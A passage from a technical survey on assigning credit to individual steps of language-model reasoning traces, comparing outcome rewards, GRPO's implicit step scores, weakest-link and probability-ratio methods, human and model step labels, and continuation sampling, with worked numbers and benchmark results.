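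The formula's bound is also more of a problem for finding early local errors than for finding fatal steps. At the 47-step horizon, with a success rate near 50%, the difference between a good and a bad step changes the success rate by at most about half a percentage point. The steps that outcomes cannot identify are therefore those that hardly affect the outcome, usually because the model repairs the mistake or later mistakes outweigh it. The effect of a step that permanently lowered V from 0.6 to nearly zero would not fade.

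Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024) found that value networks trained on outcomes give nearly constant predictions for early steps, and Emadi attributes this to the decay. If the outcomes contain almost no information about those steps, a constant is close to the best prediction. This explanation is plausible, but a network could also give nearly constant predictions because it generalizes badly from prefixes it has seen only once. Experiments on simulated chains don't rule that out.

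#### Sampling more attempts at the same problem

Emadi points out that sampling many attempts at each problem, as GRPO does, does less to extend the horizon if the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then W attempts are equivalent to only W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

Emadi tested this formula on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The average correlation was about 0.49, and 16 attempts per problem were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At a contraction of 0.90, that would add seven to eight steps to the horizon, compared with 26 if all 16 attempts were independent.

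The result is probably due to some problems being easier than others, so that two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. It suggests that a trainer who wants to learn about the model's reasoning in general should use the sampling budget on new problems. It matters less for estimating the success rate on one particular problem, because separate samples from a fixed prompt are independent, so 16 of them count in full.

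A second GSM8K test concerned how to combine step scores. A script scored the steps of 50 solutions. Eight solutions had a wrong final answer even though the script marked at least 80% of their steps correct. In six of the eight, it marked every step correct, because it checked the arithmetic but not whether the model had set up the problem properly. Emadi calls the test illustrative, and it does not measure how fast the signal decays.

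### Why the theorems do not conflict

These results range from "slightly more expensive" to "exponentially expensive", but they answer different questions:

| Result | Source of the traces | How steps produce the outcome | Goal | Cost with outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed collection | Sum | Good policy | Polynomial in H if coverage is good |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Fixed collection | Sum | Good policy | About H⁴/ε² |
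| Ren and Xie, all-success | Fixed collection | Every step must succeed | Good policy | Up to about 2^H |
| Chen and colleagues, hard case | Learner's own attempts | Sum of two rewards | Good policy | Exponential in d |
| Emadi | Fixed policy | Final state decides | Tell whether step t was good | Exponential in the distance from the end |

A right-or-wrong answer to a mathematics problem fits more than one row, but each row has its own difficulty. The answer is a sum if the last step's reward is the whole outcome and every other step's reward is zero. The last reward then depends on everything written before it, so the state has to be the entire text and coverage becomes very poor. The answer is also an all-success outcome if each step is either valid or invalid and the model never repairs a mistake. The states can then be much simpler, but the 2^H bound applies.

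The first four rows concern finding a good policy, not recovering the step rewards. Ren and Xie quantify this distinction with a coefficient that compares the difference between two sets of step rewards to the difference between their outcomes. The number of traces needed to recover the step rewards grows in proportion to this coefficient. If the candidates include both the true rewards and a version shifted by c, their outcomes never differ, so the coefficient is infinite and no amount of data is enough to recover the true rewards. The H⁴/ε² guarantee for finding a good policy still holds.

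Emadi's row describes a step across a whole population of traces in which step t was good or bad. Identifying the fatal step in a single trace also requires V at that trace's prefixes, most of which have occurred only once. The trainer in the 64-step example can do this because any new failure must contain method B at step 20, and the trainer already knows the effect of that choice from earlier traces. If a trace fails through a mistake the model has never made before, the trainer has no earlier outcomes to compare it with.

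## Can step credit be inferred from outcomes by adding assumptions?

Several methods train a model on outcomes alone and still score each step separately. They are consistent with the argument so far because each one locates errors using something other than the outcome, such as a rule about how errors behave or a language model's knowledge of mathematics.

The simplest case is a rule that fixes the scores in advance. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate whether a trace is correct from any point in it. They have no labels for intermediate points, so they set the training targets along a straight line from 0.5 at the start of the trace to its outcome at the end. If the six lines of the algebra attempt are equally long, their targets are 0.42, 0.33, 0.25, 0.17, 0.08 and 0, and these would be the same if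 the mistake were in line 2.

This can still work as training data, because a predictor trained on many traces learns the average target for each kind of prefix. Halfway through traces of equal length, that average is 0.5 + (V − 0.5)/2. A prefix with a V of 0.9 gets 0.70 and one with a V of 0.2 gets 0.35, so the straight line shrinks early differences in V without removing them. Zhuang and colleagues use the scores to choose between traces and to stop weak ones early, neither of which requires locating the error.

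### The weakest link

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* makes the more informative assumption that a trace is wrong if any of its steps is wrong, so once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too. The method trains a model to estimate the probability that each prefix contains an error. It then combines these estimates into one probability that the whole trace is wrong, and compares only that probability with the outcome.

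This can locate a mistake in the failed algebra attempt if, for example, a second attempt has the same first four lines but then continues with "6x − 14" and reaches the right answer, 14.

1. The second attempt succeeded, so all its steps are correct, including lines 1 to 4.
2. The failed attempt contains at least one wrong step. Lines 1 to 4 are correct, so the first wrong step is line 5 or line 6.

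Two outcomes have reduced six candidates to two without anyone checking the algebra. But the rule can't be used to tell which of the last two lines is the first mistake. The outcomes are consistent with "6x − 7" being right and "x = 7" being the first mistake.

A second assumption settles this. For some fixed number M, and for any set of correct prefixes, the traces that contain one of those prefixes fail at most M times as often as they succeed. If M is 9, a correct prefix must lead to the right answer at least one time in ten. Suppose 100 traces pass through "6x − 7" and all of them fail. If the line were correct, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 30,000, so the line is almost certainly wrong.

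Together, the two assumptions make V zero after the first error and at least 1/(1 + M) before it. The first local error is then the step at which V falls to zero, and we can estimate V from many outcomes. The assumptions equate two definitions of failure that often identify different steps in real traces.

The second assumption, which the paper calls mild, is demanding for hard problems. Zhu and colleagues sampled continuations from the last valid paragraph of failed traces, and in nearly 80% of cases none succeeded. This method cannot distinguish a sound prefix that almost never leads to success from a wrong one.

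#### Sharing the blame between prefixes

The most direct way to combine the estimates is to take the highest one, since a trace is wrong if any of its prefixes is wrong. When the researchers tried this, the model's estimates stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The last prefix contains the whole trace, so a model can predict the outcome from it alone.

They therefore use a weighted average, in which a prefix with estimate p has a weight proportional to e^(p/α). The number α, called the temperature, controls how far the blame is spread. Suppose the estimates for the algebra attempt are 0.1 after each of lines 1 to 4 and 0.9 after lines 5 and 6:

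| Temperature α | Weight of each prefix ending in lines 1–4 | Weight of each prefix ending in lines 5–6 | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

After a failure, training raises each line's blame estimate in proportion to that estimate's weight. This also raises the estimates for correct lines, but training on successful traces that contain those lines lowers their estimates again.

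The paper proves that the true labels are the unique best fit if the two assumptions hold, α is small enough and data are unlimited. But if α is very small, nearly all the blame goes to one prefix, and other wrong prefixes get almost no training signal. The best α was 1 in one experiment, 0.2 in another and 0.03 in a third. The researchers chose the value of 1 by testing on solutions with known error positions, so the method still used some step labels.

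#### How often it finds the first error

ProcessBench is a collection of about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. A scorer's F1 is the harmonic mean of how often it identifies the exact first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on final answers with the weakest-link method averaged an F1 of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method on the same base model.

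The average combines very different results on easy and hard problems. The model found the first error in 51.2% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but in only 15.4% and 11.3% of those in the two Olympiad-level sets. It accepted at least 84% of the correct solutions in every set, so it mostly failed by missing errors.

In another experiment, the weakest-link method scored 64.3, close to a model trained on step labels. Here, each trace's label recorded whether human annotators had marked any of its steps as wrong. This label is still one bit per trace, but it makes the weakest-link rule true by definition, and people had to check the steps to produce it. The base model and training traces also differed, so the labels may explain only part of the 24-point gap.

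### Overlapping traces in a group

GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, but Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that it also scores steps implicitly. If several traces in a group begin with the same text, their updates for that text add up. The total is the same as if each of these traces had received their average advantage.

In an earlier example, two of eight traces succeeded, and one line followed the same prefix in both successes and three failures. Its total credit was +1.73. Suppose this is line 4 of the algebra problem, and the traces then split:

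| Text | Traces that share it | Their mean outcome | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | All 8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Line 4 | 2 successes, 3 failures | 0.40 | +0.35 |
| "6x − 14" | 2 successes | 1.00 | +1.73 |
| "6x − 7" | 3 failures | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Five times +0.35 gives +1.73, up to rounding. The mean outcomes are rough estimates of V, and the estimate falls from 0.40 to zero at the mistake. The equality holds only if the trainer weights all tokens equally, whatever the length of their trace, and makes only one update per batch. The equality describes the update GRPO already makes, so it adds no information.

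The overlap between traces determines where credit is placed, because outcomes can only be compared where traces share text and then diverge. Once a trace has separated from all the others, every remaining token gets that trace's outcome. Traces can also separate for trivial reasons. If a successful trace has "So" where a failed one has "Thus", and they share no text afterwards, the choice of word gets the credit for the whole difference in outcome.

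Sullivan and Koller looked for overlap between traces while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six traces had no useful overlap, and none of 1,100 groups of 36 did. However, this is a low bar, because a group's overlap counts as useful if two traces share one more token than the whole group does. The shared portion of the traces grew sharply as training progressed and the model's answers became more alike. Sullivan and Koller did not test whether the implicit scores find the first error in a trace.

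A step with a low implicit score is not necessarily wrong. In one example, three traces share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the average for the group is 0.42. The opening gets an advantage of −0.22, even though it leads to the best trace in the group.

### Scores read from probability ratios

Another family of methods, known as implicit process rewards, compares two copies of a language model. One copy stays fixed, and the trainer adjusts the other until the following total predicts whether a trace is correct:

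total score = β × ln(probability of the trace under the adjusted copy / its probability under the fixed copy),

where β is a constant. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the total into a sum over tokens. Each step can then receive the part of the sum that belongs to its own tokens. If training has made "6x − 7" five times less likely and β is 0.05, that text scores 0.05 × ln(1/5) = −0.08.

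If only the total is known, a constant can be moved from one step's credit to the next without changing the total. Using probability ratios as the credit rules this out. Suppose two possible next steps each have a probability of 0.5 under the fixed copy, and 0.8 and 0.2 under the adjusted copy. The logarithms of the ratios are +0.47 and −0.92. Adding 0.1 to both would require probabilities that sum to more than 1. A mathematical convention therefore determines where the credit goes, and it has no particular connection with whether a step is true.

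The training also shares GRPO's weakness, since a failed trace pushes down the scores of all its tokens equally. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* includes this approach in its comparison and reports average ProcessBench scores of 30.9 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 32.5 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

### What the language model already knows

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a method that uses no outcomes. The researchers insert a mark after each step of a solution, "+" for correct or "−" for incorrect, and take the probability that a language model assigns to each mark. To score the hypothesis that step 5 contains the first error, they multiply the probabilities of "+" after steps 1 to 4 by the probability of "−" after step 5.

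If the model gives "−" a probability of 0.1 after each of the first four lines and 0.7 after line 5, the hypothesis that the first error is in line 5 scores 0.9⁴ × 0.7 = 0.46. The hypothesis that it is in line 4 scores 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.07. The inferred position of the error comes entirely from the probabilities the model assigns after each line.

To make these opinions more reliable, the method scores about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a step scorer to choose error positions with high joint scores. However, the joint score could also be high when every solution was marked as having its error in the first step, or when none was marked as having an error. The researchers therefore added a penalty that applies when these two answers make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

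With a 14-billion-parameter model, the trained scorer found the exact first error in 44% of flawed grade-school solutions and 34–35% of flawed solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Without this training, the same model, marking each solution separately, found it in 37% and 19–22%. On the Olympiad-level problems, the trained scorer, which was trained without outcomes, found errors more than twice as often as the smaller weakest-link model trained on final answers.

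#### Writing an analysis before the verdict

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses both outcomes and a language model's knowledge. The model writes an analysis of a solution, labels each of the solution's paragraphs as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't, whatever the paragraph labels. But if the model's analysis identifies the false expansion in line 5, its verdict is more likely to be correct, so training makes such analyses more common.

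This works much better than the other methods. After training on only 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model designed for long reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. The researchers also tried several approaches with another version of the same model:

| Approach | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Probability ratios, 3,200 solutions | 26.7 |
| Probability ratios, 197,000 solutions | 41.5 |
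| Labels without an analysis, before training | 47.5 |
| Labels without an analysis, after outcome-only training | 48.2 |
| Labels after an analysis, before training | 63.8 |
| Labels after an analysis, after outcome-only training | 77.7 |

The untrained model could already locate many errors when it could reason first, and it did so better than the versions trained on probability ratios. Training with outcome rewards raised its score by 13.9 points, but barely helped when the model had to give its labels immediately. Training the same model to solve problems, with rewards for correct answers, left its score at 62.8, so the gain depended on practising verification.

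Fan and colleagues offer an information-theoretic explanation. In bits, the information that the analysis contains about the step labels, beyond what the model picks up on first reading the solution, is at least

uncertainty about the outcome after the first reading
− uncertainty due to wrong verdicts
− uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

If the first term is 0.9 bits, the model gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and the last term is 0.1 bits, then the analysis must contain at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits of information about the steps.

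The guarantee weakens under three conditions, one for each term. The first term is small if the model can guess the outcome from a superficial feature of the solution, because the analysis then need not examine the steps. The second term is large if training fails to make the verdicts accurate. The third term is large if correct steps do not determine the outcome. This often happens with agents, which can fail by omitting an action even when they take no wrong ones. On a benchmark of agent runs, the method raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

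In practice, the model must also be able to check a solution in writing. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and weaker model, was trained, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The researchers think it learned to tell that a solution was wrong without working out why. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures.

Even when all the conditions hold, the inequality doesn't guarantee that the analysis locates the error. Its right-hand side is at most one bit, which is too little to identify one step in a long trace. An analysis consisting only of a correct verdict of "right" or "wrong" would satisfy it exactly. The evidence for localization is therefore experimental. In a human check of 60 solutions, the trained model located the first error in 47, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those.

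### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest-link rule does not hold when a model repairs its mistakes. If a model writes "6x − 7" but later goes back and finds 14, the rule counts every line of the trace as correct, including the false one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes removing retracted claims from each prefix before scoring it, but does not test this.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a model that estimates, for each step, the probability that it breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. Under this model, a correct answer may come from reasoning that was valid throughout or from reasoning that recovered from an error.

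A success is less informative about earlier steps when later steps can repair errors. Suppose step 2 has a 50% chance of introducing an error, and step 3 has a 50% chance of repairing that error if it occurs. The trace succeeds 75% of the time, and in a third of those successes step 2 was wrong. If repairs were impossible, a success would prove that step 2 was right.

This model scored 56.2 on ProcessBench when trained only on outcomes, 58.3 when trained only on step labels from a fifth of a human-labelled collection, and 65.8 when trained on both. Removing the possibility of repair from the combined version lowered its score to 64.5, so most of its accuracy did not depend on repair.

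In the trained model, the chance that the reasoning is valid after a step equals the repair probability plus a multiple of the chance that it was valid before. The median multiplier was only 0.092, which suggests that the score at a typical step depends mostly on the text around that step and little on the chain of earlier steps. The training signal from the outcome is also scaled by each step's multiplier as it passes back, so less than 1% remains after two median steps, although some steps preserve much more.

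Right answers reached through wrong steps cause a similar problem, since each one marks a wrong step as correct. When the weakest-link researchers replaced up to 20% of the correct traces in their human-labelled data with flawed ones labelled "correct", the average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Real errors of this kind might do more damage if a model makes the same lucky mistake repeatedly. Gan and colleagues reduced the problem by using outcome data that a 72-billion-parameter reward model had helped filter, so even their outcome-only version relied on another model's judgment of the solutions.

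Comparing traces does not always help to assign step credit. If the traces in a group share no text, GRPO's implicit step scores are just the outcomes of whole traces. If none of the traces succeeds, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and the weakest-link rule cannot rule out any step as faulty.

When every outcome in the group is 0, a scorer trained beforehand can still give lines 4 and 5 different scores, and Gan and colleagues use theirs in this situation. The identical outcomes cannot explain the difference, so it must come from successes on other problems, from step labels, or from what the language model learned before. Adding assumptions therefore changes where the information about position comes from, but a trainer still needs a source for it.

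## What do step labels add, and how reliable are they?

A *process label* is a judgment by a person, a model or a program that a particular step is right or wrong. Unlike the final outcome, it refers to a specific step. If someone correctly reports that the first error in the algebra attempt is in line 5, then lines 1 to 4 are sound and line 6 can't be the first error, which leaves one of the six candidates. If a failed trace has 64 steps that are equally likely to contain the first local error, one correct label identifying that step supplies all six bits needed to locate it.

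### How people and programs label steps

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. They labelled every step before it as correct and the rest as incorrect, which turned 1,560 solutions into 9,856 step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered ambiguous cases such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion. Before starting, each labeller had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Seeing a reference solution might have biased them towards one route.

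Models can do this work more cheaply. A *process reward model* is trained on step labels and scores each step. A prompted judge is a general language model that reads the solution, usually writes an analysis, and identifies the first wrong step. A formal checker is a program that tests whatever it can parse. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, for example, a computer algebra system marked each equation in a trace true or false.

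Line 6 of the algebra attempt shows why annotators usually stop at the first error. "x = 7" follows from "5x = 6x − 7", but it is false, so labellers could reasonably disagree about whether to mark it wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked its experts only for the earliest error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) followed the stricter convention of competition marking, which also counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong. Both approaches place the first error in line 5, although they treat line 6 differently. Stopping at the first error also saves labour, because annotators don't have to read the rest.

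### Two experiments on process and outcome supervision

The experiments of Uesato and colleagues included a fairly direct test of what step labels add. They fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions to grade-school problems, sampled 96 attempts per problem, and used a reward model to weigh the attempts and choose an answer. They trained one reward model on outcomes, then trained a copy of it further on the step labels:

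| How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model trained further on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the outcome-trained model, and the step labels added less than a percentage point on each measure. The outcome-trained model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it had learned from 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may hold only for problems where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

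Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and far more labels. They kept the problem-solving model fixed and tested how well a reward model could pick a correct solution from many attempts. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat the outcome-trained reward model regardless of the number of attempts. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model scored 63.8%.

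The two training sets were not comparable, though. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the step-labelled solutions were mostly wrong ones that an earlier reward model had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained every reward model on the same solutions and used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Labels for each step worked best. Labels from the large model that marked only whether a solution contained any error came second, and labels from checking the final answer came last.

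The middle result separates two things that step labels do. They show where an error is, and they reject solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps, which an answer checker accepts. These lucky solutions account for the gap between the bottom two results. They can't account for the gap between the top two, because one model supplied both sets of labels, so that gap is the better estimate of how much it helps to know where the error is. Lightman and colleagues attribute the smaller effect that Uesato and colleagues found to the number of labels, saying that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels and that the advantage appears as the number of step labels grows.

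Later work found that solutions with right answers contain errors much more often when the problems are hard. Zheng and colleagues had experts read such solutions, and the experts found errors in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of solutions to competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% of solutions in two Olympiad-level sets. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may do better.

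Both experiments evaluated a reward model by the solutions it chose, so neither directly measured how well it located errors. A reward model can choose good solutions without identifying where the others went wrong.

### How far do experts agree?

The labels in ProcessBench come from people with doctoral-level mathematical training, who had reference solutions to consult. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same label. About 30% of solutions never received three matching labels and were dropped. Among the remaining flawed solutions, the first three experts agreed on 66.7% of those to grade-school problems but only 47.8% of those in the hardest set. For correct solutions, the figures were 95.9% and 80.1%. ProcessBench scores therefore cover only solutions on which experts could agree, and probably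 overstate the models' ability somewhat.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to very hard physics questions. In a pilot on 18 traces, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error but only 43% on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. In the main study, physicists labelled most of the traces, while two language models separately debated all of them. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. Often, either of two adjacent steps could be defended as the first error.

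A step label that is right only half the time still gives some information about where a chain failed. Suppose a labeller correctly identifies the first error in a 12-step trace half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 11 steps at random. The named step then has a 50% chance of being the first error, and each of the others has about a 4.5% chance. The label provides 0.85 of the 3.58 bits needed to locate the error. A trainer who treated the label as certain would still penalize the wrong step in half of the traces.

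### Can models name the first error?

On ProcessBench in 2024, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini had 87.9. Small models have since scored between these two figures. The 4-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues trained on outcomes reached 85.2, and the 14-billion-parameter step scorer in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.8.

These judges do more than guess a typical position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a guess based on position alone found the first error in about 19–23% of flawed ProcessBench solutions, while two small general-purpose models found it in 32–52%. By contrast, the probes for the point of no return did not beat a rule based on length.

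Performance falls on harder material. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians spend over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in frontier models' answers to recent Olympiad problems. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 here, and weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested judges on model-written proofs in advanced mathematics, first on whether a proof was valid and then on whether the judge's reasons and error location also matched the experts'. In both benchmarks, judges were better at telling that a solution was flawed than at telling where:

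| Judge | Benchmark | F1 for whether there is an error | F1 when the location must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Hard2Verify | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard2Verify | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *AdvancedMathBench* | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *AdvancedMathBench* | 64.4 | 55.2 |

The physics study separated these two abilities more carefully. Eight monitors, from the modest Qwen3-32B to the frontier model Fable 5, read the traces, 107 of which contained an error. On average, they identified the exact first error in 26.1% of the flawed traces without the reference answer and in 37.9% with an answer described as certainly correct. The average was highest, at 41.8%, when monitors first judged each trace unaided, then saw that answer and could revise their verdict.

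Much of the help a monitor gets from the certified answer requires little reading of the argument. If a trace concludes 12 and the certified answer is 15, the trace must contain an error. Monitors that had the answer missed fewer flawed traces, but they placed their flag too late more often, in 34.7% of cases compared with 20.9% without it.

Ambiguous labels explain part of the low scores. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed, monitors found the exact step 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with the certified answer. Accepting neighbouring steps raised the monitors' score without the answer by 11.1 percentage points, but this doesn't show that they were nearly right, because flags placed at random would have gained 13.6 points.

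Yeadon and colleagues also gave monitors false information about which answers were correct. In 177 cases, a monitor working unaided had found the exact first error in a trace with a wrong answer. When the researchers told it that the wrong answer was correct, it passed the trace in 98 of those cases. When they paired sound traces with a false "correct" answer, the monitors raised many new flags, 82.9% of which blamed a step in the middle of the argument. Labels made with an answer key therefore depend on the key being right, and the researchers judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed to be wrong or physically defective.

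Judges also do poorly on long agent runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps. Two annotators agreed well on its position (kappa 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The best of six frontier judges found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such labels did better than all six.

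### Where labelling goes wrong

#### Boundaries and reading order

Some models break a solution into fragments, while others put several inferences into one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redivide every solution. If a step contains four inferences, a correct label still doesn't show which of the four is wrong. If the steps are very short, a false claim may be spread over two of them, and labellers can reasonably choose either.

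In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the first step a reader rejects may come after the step that introduced the error. For example, step 3 might assert without proof that a function is increasing, and step 7 might use this to derive a negative area. A judge reading forwards may well accept step 3 and reject step 7. Their method therefore tests each step both as a conclusion from the steps before it and as a premise for the steps after it. Where the two tests disagree, the method divides the passage into smaller parts and checks again.

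Later steps can also show that a step that looked wrong was not an error. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge without access to the later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and put it in the wrong place in 37.6%. Showing the judge the later steps reduced wrong placements to 15.7%, largely because it stopped mistaking useful detours for errors. This works for a finished trace, but a judge checking a trace as the model writes it has no later steps to see.

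#### Errors that no line contains

*Detection Is Not Enough* tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, on grade-school math problems. Two thirds of the failures contained no false equation. One of these failures was on a problem in which ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and 4, doubled the result and answered 82 instead of 18. A computer algebra system accepts 16 × 3 = 48, though a person can see that the multiplication makes no sense here. The paper's detector, which combined equation checks with other features of the text, flagged only 12% of failures with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct traces.

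Even people have difficulty labelling omissions. Suppose the solution had been "16 − 3 = 13, and 13 × 2 = 26", which leaves out the subtraction of 4. A labeller who has to give a step number would probably choose the second equation, because it treats 13 as the number of eggs left, but the arithmetic there is correct.

Labelling rules differ on whether an omission counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing, and they mark a later step only if it is wrong. The same proof could therefore have a first error under one rule and none under the other.

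#### Errors that were later repaired

A first-error label marks a mistake even if the model later corrects it. Of the 154 physics traces with right answers, 24 contained an error. In 8 of these, the model made the error in an exploratory branch or explicitly repaired it. Another 14 errors were in side claims or calculations that did not affect the answer, and only 2 undermined the argument for the answer. Under the labelling rule, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. How to treat exploration had caused the most disagreement in the pilot.

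#### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

Some judges flag almost everything. One monitor in the physics study flagged 94.5% of all traces, so it caught nearly every flawed trace but passed only 7.8% of the sound ones. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, showed that a judge's strictness is partly a general tendency that researchers can adjust. They added a fixed direction to the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter judge at its paragraph breaks. At the best setting, the judge accepted a third fewer flawed solutions. Adding the opposite direction made it reject 56.5% fewer correct solutions. When applied uniformly, each change made the other kind of mistake more common.

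False alarms matter most when errors are rare. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter scorer accepts 78.3% of correct solutions and finds the exact error in 72.5% of flawed ones. At these rates, if 75 of 100 solutions were correct, it would locate the error in about 18 flawed solutions and wrongly flag about 16 correct ones. A trainer could avoid most of these false alarms by labelling only solutions with wrong answers, but would then miss bad reasoning that still reached the right answer.

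### Valid steps and recoverable chains

Even a perfect first-error label would not show whether the trace could still have reached a solution. In puzzles with exact rules, Li and colleagues check separately whether a step is *sound*, meaning that it follows from the rules and the current state, and whether a solution is still reachable. Dividing 6 by 6 in the game with four sixes is sound, even though no solution is reachable afterward.

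Labelling instructions sometimes combine the two questions. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Rahman and colleagues count an agent's step as an error only if, among other things, it leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Yet agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained an error. The annotators may have applied that condition loosely, or people may not be able to judge reliably from the record of a run which errors an agent will repair.

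Suppose two models each continue the algebra attempt after line 5. One substitutes its answer back into the fraction and corrects itself six times in ten, while the other never checks. The first local error is in line 5 for both, but V after that line is 0.6 for the first model and zero for the second. A labeller who reads only those five lines cannot tell which model will continue them.

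## What do continuations from a prefix add, and what do they cost?

Continuations can show whether the model would have recovered from line 5, which reading the line can't. An experimenter cuts the trace after a step, estimates V from K continuations, then repeats this at other steps and compares the estimates.

Suppose 18 of 20 continuations succeed when the algebra attempt is cut after line 4, and 4 of 20 succeed when it is cut after line 5. The estimated drop in V is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.11, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The difficulty of the problem can't explain it either, because both sets of continuations come from the same model and share the same problem and first four lines. They differ in that the second set starts with the false line 5 already written, while the first set could write something else there. Two complete traces usually differ in so many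 places that comparing their outcomes reveals little about the effect of any one difference.

Sampling continuations from a prefix helps locate the failure because the steps up to that point stay fixed. If several continuations from step 32 of a failed 64-step trace succeed, the fatal step almost certainly came after step 32. The checker still evaluates only final answers, so nobody has to judge whether a step is true.

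*Math-Shepherd* (2024) used continuations in this way to label steps without human annotators, and trained a process reward model on the labels. In its simpler version, a step counted as good if at least one continuation from it reached the right answer. This label depends on how many continuations are sampled. A prefix with a V of 0.05 has a 34% chance of at least one success in 8 continuations, and a 96% chance in 64.

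### How many continuations does one prefix need?

If the model succeeds with probability V, then K continuations all fail with probability (1 − V)^K. The 95% upper bound on V after K failures is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

| Continuations, all failed | 95% upper bound on V | Chance of this result if V is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
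| 4 | 0.53 | 66% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 29 | 0.098 | 4.7% |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

Eight failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds three times in ten. An experimenter who wants 95% confidence that V is below 0.1 needs 29 continuations that all fail, or 46 if one succeeds.

The 29-failure test works best when V is practically zero. A prefix with a V of 0.05 also counts as unrecoverable at the 0.1 threshold, but 29 continuations from it would include at least one success 77% of the time. The experimenter would then have to keep sampling to determine whether V is below 0.1.

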